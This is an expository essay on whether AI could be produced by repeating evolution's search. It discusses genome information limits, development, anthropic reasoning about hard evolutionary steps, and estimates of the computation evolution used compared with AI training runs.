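Whatever rules it encodes, a genome of 6 × 10⁹ bits can distinguish at most 2 to the power of 6 × 10⁹ brains, a tiny fraction of the possible wirings. The detail in a brain must therefore come from using the same rules repeatedly, or from outside the genome, through chance and experience. Mitchell and Cheney point out that genetically identical animals differ even when they grow up in nearly identical surroundings.

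People have drawn opposite conclusions from the size of the genome. Hiesinger mentions AI researchers who think a gigabyte is so little that they can ignore the genome and study only learning. Zador concludes that the genome holds a great deal of behaviour in compressed form. The genome's size is compatible with both views, since it only rules out a complete list of the brain's connections. The behaviour of newborn animals is better evidence, and it supports Zador's view. A colt walks within hours and a spider hunts from birth, which leaves almost no time for learning. The evidence from humans is less clear, because they spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal.

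It can also be hard to separate what is innate from what is learned. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire only when the rat is in a particular place. Zador notes that a pup forms a map of its surroundings from such cells the first time it explores outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but the content of each map depends on where the pup goes.

### What kind of description a genome is

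Mitchell and Cheney argue that comparing the genome to a blueprint, a program or a recipe is too vague to build a theory on. They object to "blueprint", which popular accounts often use, because the parts of a blueprint correspond to the parts of the building, and because a blueprint shows the result without explaining how to build it and leaves little room for variation. "Program" is better, but it suggests orderly instructions that someone could read one after another. "Recipe" is better still, because a cook relies on chemistry that the recipe never describes, much as an embryo relies on the mechanics of folding.

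They propose that the genome is a generative model, and they compare it to a kind of neural network called an autoencoder. The first half of an autoencoder compresses an image, say of a horse, into a few numbers, and the second half rebuilds the image from them. Training adjusts both halves until the copy is close to the original. With so few numbers, the network has to rely on what horses have in common. After training, one can choose new values for the numbers and run only the second half to produce a horse that was not in the training images. In the comparison, the DNA holds the few numbers, development corresponds to the second half, and evolution corresponds to the first.

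The proposal accounts for how breeders can change one trait and leave others alone, even though most traits depend on many genes and most genes affect many traits. Networks that generate faces behave similarly. Individual numbers inside them do not correspond to age or spectacles, but certain combinations do, so a user can add spectacles without making the face older. But biologists already knew about the breeding results, so accounting for them is a weaker test of the proposal than a new prediction would be.

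The comparison is least convincing for evolution itself. The first half of an autoencoder takes in the image directly, but no process takes in an animal's body and writes a summary of it into the genes. Selection only makes some genomes more common than others. Mitchell and Cheney acknowledge that this is indirect, and they list how evolution assigns credit to the parts of the network as an open question. They also note that an embryo, unlike an autoencoder, has to build its own decoder as it develops, since every new type of cell reads the genome differently.

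In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, Hiesinger draws the stronger conclusion that the information in a brain has to unfold through a process of growth that takes time and energy and has no shortcuts. He explains in the interview that the description needed to grow a brain is short and a description of the result would be very long, but that nobody can predict the result from the short description without growing it. This is plausible. The behavior of a cell with two rules is easy to work out by hand, but the outcome is much harder to predict when thousands of genes interact noisily in cells that push and signal to one another.

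He also thinks that anything close to human intelligence will require growth and evolutionary selection, but this does not follow from the difficulty of predicting which brain a particular genome will produce. An engineer only needs some network that works, and may find it by another route. Anyone with the file of a trained digital network can also copy it without repeating the training, which cannot be done with a brain.

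Hiesinger reports that he and his colleagues tried growing networks from artificial genomes and selecting the ones that worked, but for a single task this took far more time and energy than ordinary training. He expected the method to be more useful for learning many tasks, since a network trained on one task tends to forget it when it learns the next. Training on broad data has turned out to be another way to get a wider range of abilities, without growing networks from a genome. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that early language models trained on narrow collections of text did not generalise well, and that generalisation began when developers trained on text from all over the internet. A model trained this way could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, although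 it had never seen that exact problem.

This evidence comes from tasks for which people have written down an enormous number of examples. Hiesinger's favourite counterexample is the monarch butterfly, which weighs half a gram and migrates thousands of kilometres. In 2022 he doubted that anyone was close to training a randomly connected network to do everything a monarch does.

### How development corrects errors

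Growth may also have made evolution's search easier. In Web of Stories' *Morphogenesis as an adaptive process*, Hillis says that most people who simulate evolution treat an organism as a bag of genes and score it directly. In nature, development comes between the genes and the score, and he compares it to an editor. If a mutation changes the timing of growth so that an animal gets an extra arm, the arm will have bones, a blood supply, and nerves that connect to the brain. Learning can then correct what development has not, as when a dog born with three legs learns to walk fairly well.

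Blood vessels and nerves grow into an extra arm by the same local rules as in a normal arm. Tissue short of oxygen releases signals that attract blood vessels, wherever the tissue is, and axons follow the cues they meet. If the genome encoded every vessel and nerve directly, adding an arm would need thousands of matching mutations at once.

In *Morphogenesis for the Design of Design*, the physicist Neil Gershenfeld says that almost any change to a genome is either harmless or fatal. The genes controlling body plan are an exception, he says, because rearranging them gives interesting results, such as flippers in place of wings. He also says that the genome holds a developmental program that produces five fingers when it runs, without storing the number five anywhere. Engineers who let evolution search over programs of this kind, instead of over finished designs, might have far fewer bad candidates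 to score.

Development does not correct every error. The flies with a faulty *roundabout* gene kept their misrouted axons. Some people are born without all or part of the corpus callosum, the bundle of more than 200 million axons that joins the two halves of the brain, and Budday and her colleagues report that this often occurs with profound intellectual disability. The local rules still work when an arm is in an odd place, but they fail when the rules themselves are faulty. The rules also had to evolve. Selection had to find blood vessels that respond to oxygen before any animal could benefit from them, so an engineer who wants the easier search has to supply such rules or spend resources evolving them.

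### Building a brain and inventing one

The embryo is good evidence that parts with no understanding can assemble an intelligent whole. Hiesinger recounts that in the 1930s and 1940s most scientists thought the brain's wiring must come from some plastic form of learning, and that Roger Sperry contradicted his own famous supervisors by arguing that molecular interactions between growing neurons could produce it. Later discoveries of molecules such as netrin and Slit have largely confirmed Sperry's view.

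An embryo builds a brain from a solution that evolution has already found, so it is not evidence that such parts can invent an intelligent whole. Similarly, someone can build a radio from a kit without knowing how a radio works, because the designer of the kit knew. A fertilised egg starts with a genome very like those that produced working brains in its parents, and its cells do not try out different designs for a brain and compare the results. Selection did that over hundreds of millions of years, on what Zador puts at "countless quadrillions of individuals". The nine months of pregnancy are the time it takes to carry out that solution, so an engineer cannot use them to estimate how long it would take to find one.

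Development does include some searching. The young brain makes more synapses than it needs, and activity determines which ones survive, so it can end up with connections that no gene specifies. But the genome influences how many extra synapses form and which kinds of activity preserve them. An engineer who imitated this process would first have to find rules that work equally well.

Training a neural network with an existing program is a closer parallel to embryonic development. Someone who runs the program until it produces a capable network has done roughly what an embryo does, but the hard part was finding the program in the first place.

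### What corresponds to the genome in machine learning

One possible counterpart to the genome is the code that trains a network. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes compares the human genome to the stored code for training and running an AI system, learning within a lifetime to the training, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained network. Evolution has no counterpart in this comparison because engineers wrote the code, and Byrnes thinks it shouldn't have one. He argues that automated search is good at producing very complicated things that need little computation to run, such as a program that recognises trucks. A learning algorithm rests on a few simple principles but may need weeks on a supercomputer, so he expects people to design it themselves.

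Like a genome, the code for training a neural network is short and produces a large network only after a long process. But training usually starts from random weights, so the network can do nothing useful at first, whereas a colt can walk soon after birth.

The architecture, the pattern of connections the designer fixes before training, is a closer match for the wiring rules in a genome. Zador's example is the convolutional network, which engineers based partly on the visual cortex. Suppose a layer takes a 100-by-100-pixel image and has one output per pixel. Connecting every input to every output takes 10⁸ weights. A convolutional layer can instead apply the same nine weights to each three-by-three patch of the image. Reusing the weights is useful because a cat looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Training must still set the values of those nine weights, though, whereas many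 animals inherit circuits that already work.

Others compare evolution with pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text. In this comparison, the pretrained weights correspond to the genome. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, calls pretraining "crappy evolution". A zebra can run minutes after birth because evolution has built in the ability. Karpathy says no one knows how to repeat that process for a machine, but that imitating internet documents also produces a system with much already built in, which further training can improve.

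In the same conversation, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), Patel objected that evolution has to pass everything through about three gigabytes of DNA. (He apparently counts one byte per base pair, four times as much as needed.) He said that a model's weights are already the brain, whereas the sperm and egg contain no brain. Evolution therefore seems closer to finding an algorithm that acquires knowledge than to supplying the knowledge. Karpathy agreed that some "miraculous compression" must be going on.

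Patel himself calculates that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its training data. That is roughly 10¹² bits in total, more than 150 times the capacity of the human genome. Pretraining compresses its data severely, but the result is still far larger than anything an animal inherits.

Amodei places pretraining between evolution and human learning. Models need trillions of tokens, far more words than any person encounters, and he thinks this is partly because models start as blank slates and people do not. No single part of an AI system matches the genome well, because a genome both sets up learning and supplies abilities that work from birth. In machine learning, the setup comes mostly from the code and architecture, and the abilities come mostly from the trained weights.

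### Whether copying whole weights loses something

An engineer can duplicate a trained network by copying every weight. To teach the network a related task, the engineer can start from those weights and train a little more, which researchers call transfer learning. An animal cannot pass on its brain this way, because its offspring get only the genome.

Zador suspects that the genome's limited capacity is useful. His argument starts from overfitting, in which a model with too much freedom matches its examples exactly and fails on new ones. A straight line through 2, 4, 6, 8 gives 10 as the next number, but a polynomial of degree four can pass through the same four points and give 42. Limiting a model's flexibility rules out such answers, and the genome might limit the brain's wiring in a similar way. It has no room for a separate circuit for every situation, so selection must favour wiring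 rules that work in many. The similar wiring of the visual and auditory cortex fits this idea. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* reports further support from artificial networks generated from descriptions much smaller than the networks themselves.

Zador also argues that the human genome's small size may be an advantage as well as a constraint, since genomes can be much larger. One lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of the human one. But a human genome 40 times larger would still be about 15,000 times too small to list the brain's connections, so the bottleneck would remain. The existence of huge genomes also doesn't show that selection kept the human one small to make brains adaptable.

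Karpathy has a similar worry from an engineering perspective. He says that pretraining both fills the network with knowledge and builds small internal algorithms for solving problems and learning from the prompt. He thinks the knowledge may be holding the models back, because they rely on it and do badly when a task is unlike anything on the internet. He would like to remove much of it and keep a "cognitive core". A genomic bottleneck might do something similar, since a general method for learning facts takes up much less space than the facts themselves.

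Karpathy's second point, however, suggests that a network can acquire general methods without a bottleneck between generations. Researchers have trained networks on sequences of paired numbers that lie on a line, and the networks learned to fit a new line from the examples in their input, with no change to their weights. Gradient descent had found a small learning procedure, which is roughly what Patel credits evolution with finding. Byrnes considered a similar case, the language model GPT-3, but did not count it because he doubted that this type of learning would be enough for general intelligence.

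The experiment by Midler and Pan Vazquez is also relevant to Zador's claim. Their evolved networks learned a task about ten times faster than unevolved ones, even though each inherited a full set of starting weights rather than a compressed one. However, they learned quickly only on the task they had evolved on, and Zador's claim is about new tasks. The journal's editors called the evidence "incomplete" and were unsure how far the method differed from earlier work.

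Compression also has a drawback, because each generation of animals has to relearn what its parents learned. A child of two mathematicians has to learn arithmetic from the beginning, while a copied network keeps everything its predecessor learned. An engineer who has plenty of data and wants a useful system may therefore do better without a bottleneck. The case for a bottleneck is strongest where examples are scarce, because people still learn from far fewer words than language models do. Amodei calls this difference a genuine puzzle but guesses that it doesn't matter in practice, since a trained model adapts well to new material within a long prompt. If he is wrong, a bottleneck is one possible remedy, though people's advantage may come from something else, such as the huge number of animals over which selection shaped their genome.

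## What the history of life says about how hard intelligence is to evolve

An embryo can build a brain because natural selection had already found the instructions. An engineer who repeated a similar search would have a fair chance of success if selection finds such instructions on most planets with life, but would probably fail if it found them on Earth only by extraordinary luck. Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that no such luck was necessary, and the obvious support for this assumption is that intelligence evolved here.

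### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence* compares intelligence with sonar, which some animals have evolved. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so its presence on Earth suggests that it isn't. We can't make the same inference about intelligence, because intelligent creatures always live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however hard that was. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can be observed only in places that produced observers. Some estimates of how much computation evolution used include a correction for it.

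Shulman and Bostrom contrast two hypotheses. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path of small improvements leads to intelligence, and intelligent life evolves on most planets with life. Under "Hard Intelligence", workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and intelligent life evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Because of the selection effect, it seems we can't tell which hypothesis is true from the fact that we evolved.

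The comparison assumes a universe so large that intelligence arises somewhere even at those odds. In a small universe, we would expect no intelligent life if Hard Intelligence were true, so our existence would be strong evidence against it. Some cosmological theories describe an infinite universe, so the assumption is not outlandish.

### Two rules and a coin toss

Whether our existence tells us anything about how hard intelligence is to evolve depends on a disputed rule of reasoning. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people and puts them in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people and puts them in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Suppose you are one of these people, you know the setup, and you see that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

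The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some reference class, such as everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. Finding that you are in one of those ten rooms therefore favours heads by 100 to 1.

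Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more people like you exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so it starts out a hundred times as likely as heads. The low room number then favours heads by 100 to 1, as before, and the two factors cancel.

| | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads before you see the number | 1/2 | 1/101 |
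| Chance of heads once you know it is 10 or lower | 100/101 | 1/2 |
| How far our existence favours Non-hard over Hard Intelligence | Not at all | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 |

The last row applies the rules to evolution. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true, so self-sampling favours neither. Self-indication multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that hypothesis predicts that many times more civilisations. Even if other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable, someone following this rule would still be practically certain that it was false.

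The self-indication assumption favours easier evolution only up to a point. If intelligence usually appeared within a few million years, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours. We also see no aliens, and the assumption favours explanations in which civilisations are common but either cannot cross interstellar space or destroy themselves before they can.

It is suspicious that self-indication yields such a confident conclusion about biology from so little biological evidence. The rule also implies that anyone who gives any chance at all to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are. The weakness of self-sampling is that its answer can depend on the reference class. If the class contains only people who already know that they are in the first ten rooms, the chance of heads stays at one half. Philosophers have not settled which rule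 is right. Since self-indication makes the fossil record nearly irrelevant to Hard Intelligence, the details of that record matter mainly to people who reject self-indication.

### Clever animals outside the human line

Under self-sampling, the selection effect guarantees only that we will observe what our own evolution required. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets like ours. Finding it on Earth then makes the second possibility a hundred times as likely as the first. The same reasoning applies to intelligent animals that are not our ancestors.

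The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, and earthworms descend from it too. Yet octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they use tools, remember and communicate by sight. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and have some sense of number. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

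Shulman and Bostrom argue that each case of separate evolution in these animals rules out one candidate for the improbable part of our history, such as complex learning or tool use, and so lowers the total probability that intelligence is hard to evolve.

It was long unclear whether intelligence had evolved separately in crows, because birds and mammals might have inherited the circuits for complex thought from a common ancestor that lived about 320 million years ago. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), Harvey Karten found in the 1960s that a region of the bird brain called the dorsal ventricular ridge has circuits like those of the mammalian cortex, and he concluded that both groups had inherited them. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the ridge and the cortex grow from different areas of the pallium, a part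 of the forebrain that all vertebrates have. He concluded that they had evolved separately.

In February 2025 the journal *Science* published three studies that bear on the dispute. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues compared chicks, mice and geckos. In all three, one kind of neuron receives sensory signals from the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain), a second kind combines them, and a third sends the result out. The researchers injected chick embryos on different days with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA, which let them see where the neurons formed on each day ended up.

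The receiving neurons form first in the chick's ridge, but in the mouse cortex other neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse join the circuit and combine signals, while their counterparts in the visual part of the chick's ridge do not join the circuit. Geckos have one circuit that develops as in mammals and another that develops as in the chick's ridge. The team also confirmed that the ridge and the cortex come from different regions of the embryo, and concluded that birds and mammals evolved similar circuits independently.

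Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, recorded which genes were active in 91,829 individual cells from the pallium of adult chickens and compared the results with cells from mice and lizards. Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, had clear counterparts in the mouse. So did the excitatory neurons of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. But the excitatory neurons in most other parts of the pallium had diverged, so birds appear to make similar circuits from different cells.

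The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, found more similarities between birds and mammals. Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and their colleagues used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses. Inhibitory and non-neuronal cells matched closely across species. Quanta Magazine reports that chickens, mice and humans also share some of the DNA that guides the development of the ridge or the cortex. Specialists still disagree. Maria Tosches thinks Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün thinks the results are closer to Karten's ideas.

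These studies strengthen the case for counting birds and mammals as separate instances of intelligence evolving, though they concern sensory circuits in rather ordinary animals. Nobody has traced the origin of whatever lets a crow plan or make tools. Güntürkün says a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one, which at least suggests that evolution has found more than one good way to arrange neurons.

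### What these animals inherited from a common ancestor

Shulman and Bostrom point out that nervous systems evolved only once on Earth, so the intelligence of octopuses and crows isn't evidence that neurons were easy to evolve. The common ancestor of these animals might also have had some obscure feature that made its nervous system unusually easy to extend. Eyes are an example of how this could happen. They have evolved in many lineages, with very different structures, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and some of the same regulatory genes, inherited from a common ancestor.

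Luck in the environment would be just as hard to detect, because every lineage on a planet shares it. For example, a mass extinction that cleared the way for both birds and mammals would make their success look more independent than it was. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that geology or the absence of meteor impacts would correspond to a serious problem for AI designers. They take neurons more seriously as a possible obstacle, because computer models of single neurons predict a great deal but could still miss something subtle that matters.

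### Carter's argument from our late arrival

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter tried to estimate the difficulty of evolving intelligence from the time it took on Earth. People appeared after nearly five billion years, and he expected Earth to stay habitable for about ten billion, the lifetime of the Sun in its present stable phase. Biology does not predict how long intelligence should take on average, so it would be a coincidence if the average were close to the lifetime of a star. If it were far shorter, we should find ourselves on a young planet. Carter therefore concluded that the average is far longer, and that most planets like Earth become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves. On the rare planet where it does evolve, it has to arrive before that deadline, so it is likely to arrive fairly late.

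He attributed the improbability to a small number of "hard steps", each essential to our evolution and each taking longer on average than the planet stays habitable. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and you hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. One lock might take ten hours on average and another a million years, but in successful attempts both take about 0.2 or 0.3 hours, because a longer delay would have used up the hour. The timing of a successful history can therefore help show how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was.

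The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* grows in proportion to *t*ⁿ. Among planets that succeed within a habitable lifetime *T*, the share that have succeeded by time *t* is therefore (*t*/*T*)ⁿ, and their average time of success is *T* × *n*/(*n* + 1). Carter's figures fit a single step best. Later work lowered the estimate of Earth's habitable lifetime, because the brightening Sun will probably end it in about a billion years. The table takes *T* as 5.7 billion years, so people appeared at 4.56 billion years, 80 per cent of the way through. The last column allows for environmental delays.

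| Hard steps | Average arrival (billion years) | Chance of arriving by 4.56 billion years | Average arrival with 1.5 billion years of delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 | 80% | not applicable |
| 2 | 3.80 | 64% | 4.30 |
| 3 | 4.28 | 51% | 4.65 |
| 4 | 4.56 | 41% | 4.86 |
| 7 | 4.99 | 21% | 5.18 |
| 20 | 5.43 | 1% | 5.50 |

Without delays, four steps fit best. Shulman and Bostrom treat seven as roughly the limit, although a chance of one in five is too high to rule it out. Hundreds of steps are practically impossible, so luck cannot have sped up our evolution evenly throughout. But a limit on the number of steps does not settle the overall odds, since five steps with a chance of 10⁻²⁰⁰ each would still mean that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

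Our late arrival also counts against the view that intelligence is very easy to evolve. Shulman notes that if it were, it could well have appeared in the first 1 per cent of Earth's habitable period.

### Whether the environment explains the delay

Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves quickly on average, partly because he found it hard to think of anything that would have delayed us. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reply that Earth scientists can easily suggest a cause. The early atmosphere had almost no oxygen. The level rose above a trace between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago and came close to today's only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present level, and the air has reliably contained that much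 for only the last 9 per cent of Earth's history. People may have evolved late because the planet could not support them earlier.

Mills and colleagues examine five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These are spaced fairly evenly, on average 0.84 billion years apart, as Carter's model predicts. However, the main reason to think them improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, and they offer other explanations for that.

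An innovation that seems unique may also have evolved in lineages that died out. Plants and algae owe their photosynthesis to a bacterium that an ancestral cell took in more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done something similar with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. They know of only three *Paulinella* species that photosynthesize. If these had lived and died out a billion years earlier, biologists would probably not know about the second case.

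An event can also be unique without having been unlikely if the first lineage to succeed prevents others from following, either by occupying the available niche or by changing the planet. For instance, life began when the air had no oxygen, and photosynthesis later added oxygen to it.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter. Their account also requires that the environmental changes were likely. If the rise of oxygen depended on an unlikely geological event, there would still be a hard step, though not a biological one.

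*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) keeps the hard steps but accepts that the environment caused long delays between them. Photosynthesis took about half a billion years to change the atmosphere, and eukaryotes took a billion or more to create the conditions for large animals. If these delays add up to 1.5 billion years, the hard steps have to fit into the remaining 4.2 billion. The observed arrival at 4.56 billion years then falls between the average arrival times for two and three hard steps (last column of the table). Watson suggests that oxygen-producing photosynthesis and eukaryotes were two of the steps, and counts the origin of humans as another.

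Astronomers may eventually test these views by observing planets around other stars. Watson expects oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life to be very rare, while Mills and colleagues expect them to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Oxygen can also form without life, so Watson recommends looking for a gas such as methane alongside it.

### From clever animals to people

The result of that test would matter less for building artificial intelligence than for looking for intelligent life elsewhere. Engineers who already have computers do not need to evolve photosynthesis or complex cells, so those steps could be as improbable as Carter thought without making artificial intelligence any harder to build. An improbable step in the evolution of brains would be a more serious obstacle. Octopuses, elephants and crows provide evidence about how complex learning evolved from simple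 nervous systems, but human-level ability has appeared only once.

Watson argues that a species capable of technology could have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, and takes the absence of one before humans as a sign that the last step was unlikely. That absence is reasonable evidence that the step was not quick. But a hard step is defined as one that takes longer on average than the several billion years for which a planet is habitable, and a step that usually took 500 million years could easily have produced the same record.

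The fact that humans are the only technological species on Earth is weak evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve, because humans may have prevented competitors from appearing. They have caused mass extinctions and now dominate the niche of tool-using animals, so a newly evolved civilisation would usually find no equals on its planet even if such species evolved easily. Researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. Mills and colleagues add that anthropologists have struggled to find any single ability behind human technology that other animals entirely lack, which suggests that the difference is more one of degree.

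Human intelligence may be hard to evolve even if it differs from animal intelligence only in degree. Shulman and Bostrom compare animal intelligence with a chess program that beats every human player but is no use for other tasks. A crow's brain may also work by methods that do not extend to human-level thought, even if evolution found those methods easily. The timing model makes more than one hard step very unlikely in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, but it does not rule out one. If there was one, and it was as improbable as it would be under Hard Intelligence, an engineer who copied evolution might have to simulate a vast number of planets before the search succeeded on any of them.

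## Estimates of the computation evolution used

If evolution needed no extraordinary luck to produce human intelligence, anyone with a fast enough computer could in principle get the same result by repeating its search. Two well-known estimates of the computation required start from the work that animals' nervous systems have done. Both count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of computer arithmetic, such as one addition. A computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The estimates' inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so an error of a factor of two or three hardly matters.

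### A billion years of insect brains

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons rather than organisms. About 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells are alive today, but only 10¹⁹ insects, so a count of organisms would consist almost entirely of microbes. They left microbes out because engineers have electric power and do not need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. They chose neurons because the insights that matter for intelligence may lie in nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. Scoring the candidates is also usually the part of evolutionary search that takes the most computation, and scoring them for intelligence probably means simulating their brains as they develop and learn.

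If all 10¹⁹ insects had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. Multiplying by ten to include other animals gives 10²⁵. This estimate is deliberately high, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Before farming, there were fewer than 10⁷ people, and together they had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons, less than one ten-millionth of the total.

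The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how detailed the model is. Very simple models need about 1,000 FLOP per second. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the electric currents through the cell's membrane, needs 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as the Hodgkin–Huxley model. Models that treat groups of neurons as units can use 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the very simple models.

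Shulman and Bostrom then asked how fast a computer would have to be to get through a billion years of this in one year. It would have to run a billion times faster than life, so its speed in FLOP per second would be

10²⁵ neurons × cost per neuron × 10⁹

The published estimate ranges from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper end is correct, because the most detailed models need about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per neuron, and 10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴. The lower end should be 10³⁴, a thousand times the published figure, because the least demanding models need 1 FLOP per second per neuron. Subtracting the last three orders of magnitude twice would give 10³¹, but the paper doesn't show how it reached that figure.

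The corrected figure also fits their conclusion better. They wrote that even a century of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more powerful chips, would not close the gap between this range and the fastest computer of the time, Japan's K computer. The K computer ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At their rate of one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, a century adds 15 orders and brings the speed to 10³¹. That would just reach the published lower end, but it is only a thousandth of the corrected 10³⁴.

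### A billion years of worms

The other estimate comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when it would become affordable to train "transformative AI", which she defined as software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She compared the computation this training would need with six quantities from biology, which she called anchors. The evolution anchor is the computation that all animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons.

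Neurons probably appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For the computation in each second, Cotra used nematodes, the phylum of small worms that includes *C. elegans*. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² of them are alive at any time, and she took 10²¹. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumed that each worm performs 10⁴ FLOP per second. The total is

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ creatures × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

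She compared her estimate for worms with one for humans. Seven billion human brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each total 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, close to the worms' 10²⁵. But the human population was far smaller for nearly all of the past, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed much the same, so she used the worm figure as the average over time.

Some later accounts give the wrong number for the evolution anchor. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten), puts it at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure.

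Shulman and Bostrom give a computing speed, while Cotra gives a total amount of computation. Multiplying the speed of a one-year run by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10⁷, gives the run's total.

| Estimate | Cost per neuron (FLOP per second) | Speed for a one-year run (FLOP per second) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, groups of neurons | 1 | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
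| The same, very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| The same, Hodgkin–Huxley neurons | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| The same, most detailed neurons | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵¹ |
| Cotra | about 33 | 3 × 10³³ | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra's total is therefore close to the corrected lower end of the earlier range, but the agreement is partly luck. Her 10⁴ FLOP per second for a worm with 302 neurons is about 33 FLOP per second per neuron. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's neuron count would give 10⁴³ FLOP, a hundred times her total, mostly because their count of insects is generous.

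Disagreement about how much computation to attribute to a neuron matters far more, since estimates span ten orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, note a similar spread in published estimates for the whole human brain, from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. They also doubt that FLOP are a suitable unit for measuring what evolution did.

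Almost all the computation in both totals comes from animals that were not our ancestors. Selection among insects 50 million years ago did nothing to improve primate brains, although those insects may have fed our ancestors or carried their diseases. Using Cotra's figure for the brain, 10⁷ early humans would have performed 10²² FLOP per second, a thousandth of the rate she assigns to the worms. Counting only the lineage that led to humans would give a smaller total, at least for its later stages.

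### Comparison with AI training runs

The research institute Epoch AI lists xAI's language model Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's total is 200 trillion times as large. At the speed she assigns to them, the world's nervous systems perform as much computation in 50 seconds as Grok 4's training run.

Figures for individual models are often approximate, because many developers do not publish them. Where Epoch AI infers a model's training computation from its test scores, the result is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Newer models have probably used more computation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both the error and any such increase are trivial compared with a gap of 14 orders of magnitude.

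Training computation for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a single run would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP in about 20 years, though this would require very large increases in spending and chip efficiency. Developers may also not want to increase training computation that far. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic has disclosed that its frontier models mostly use no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often considerably less.

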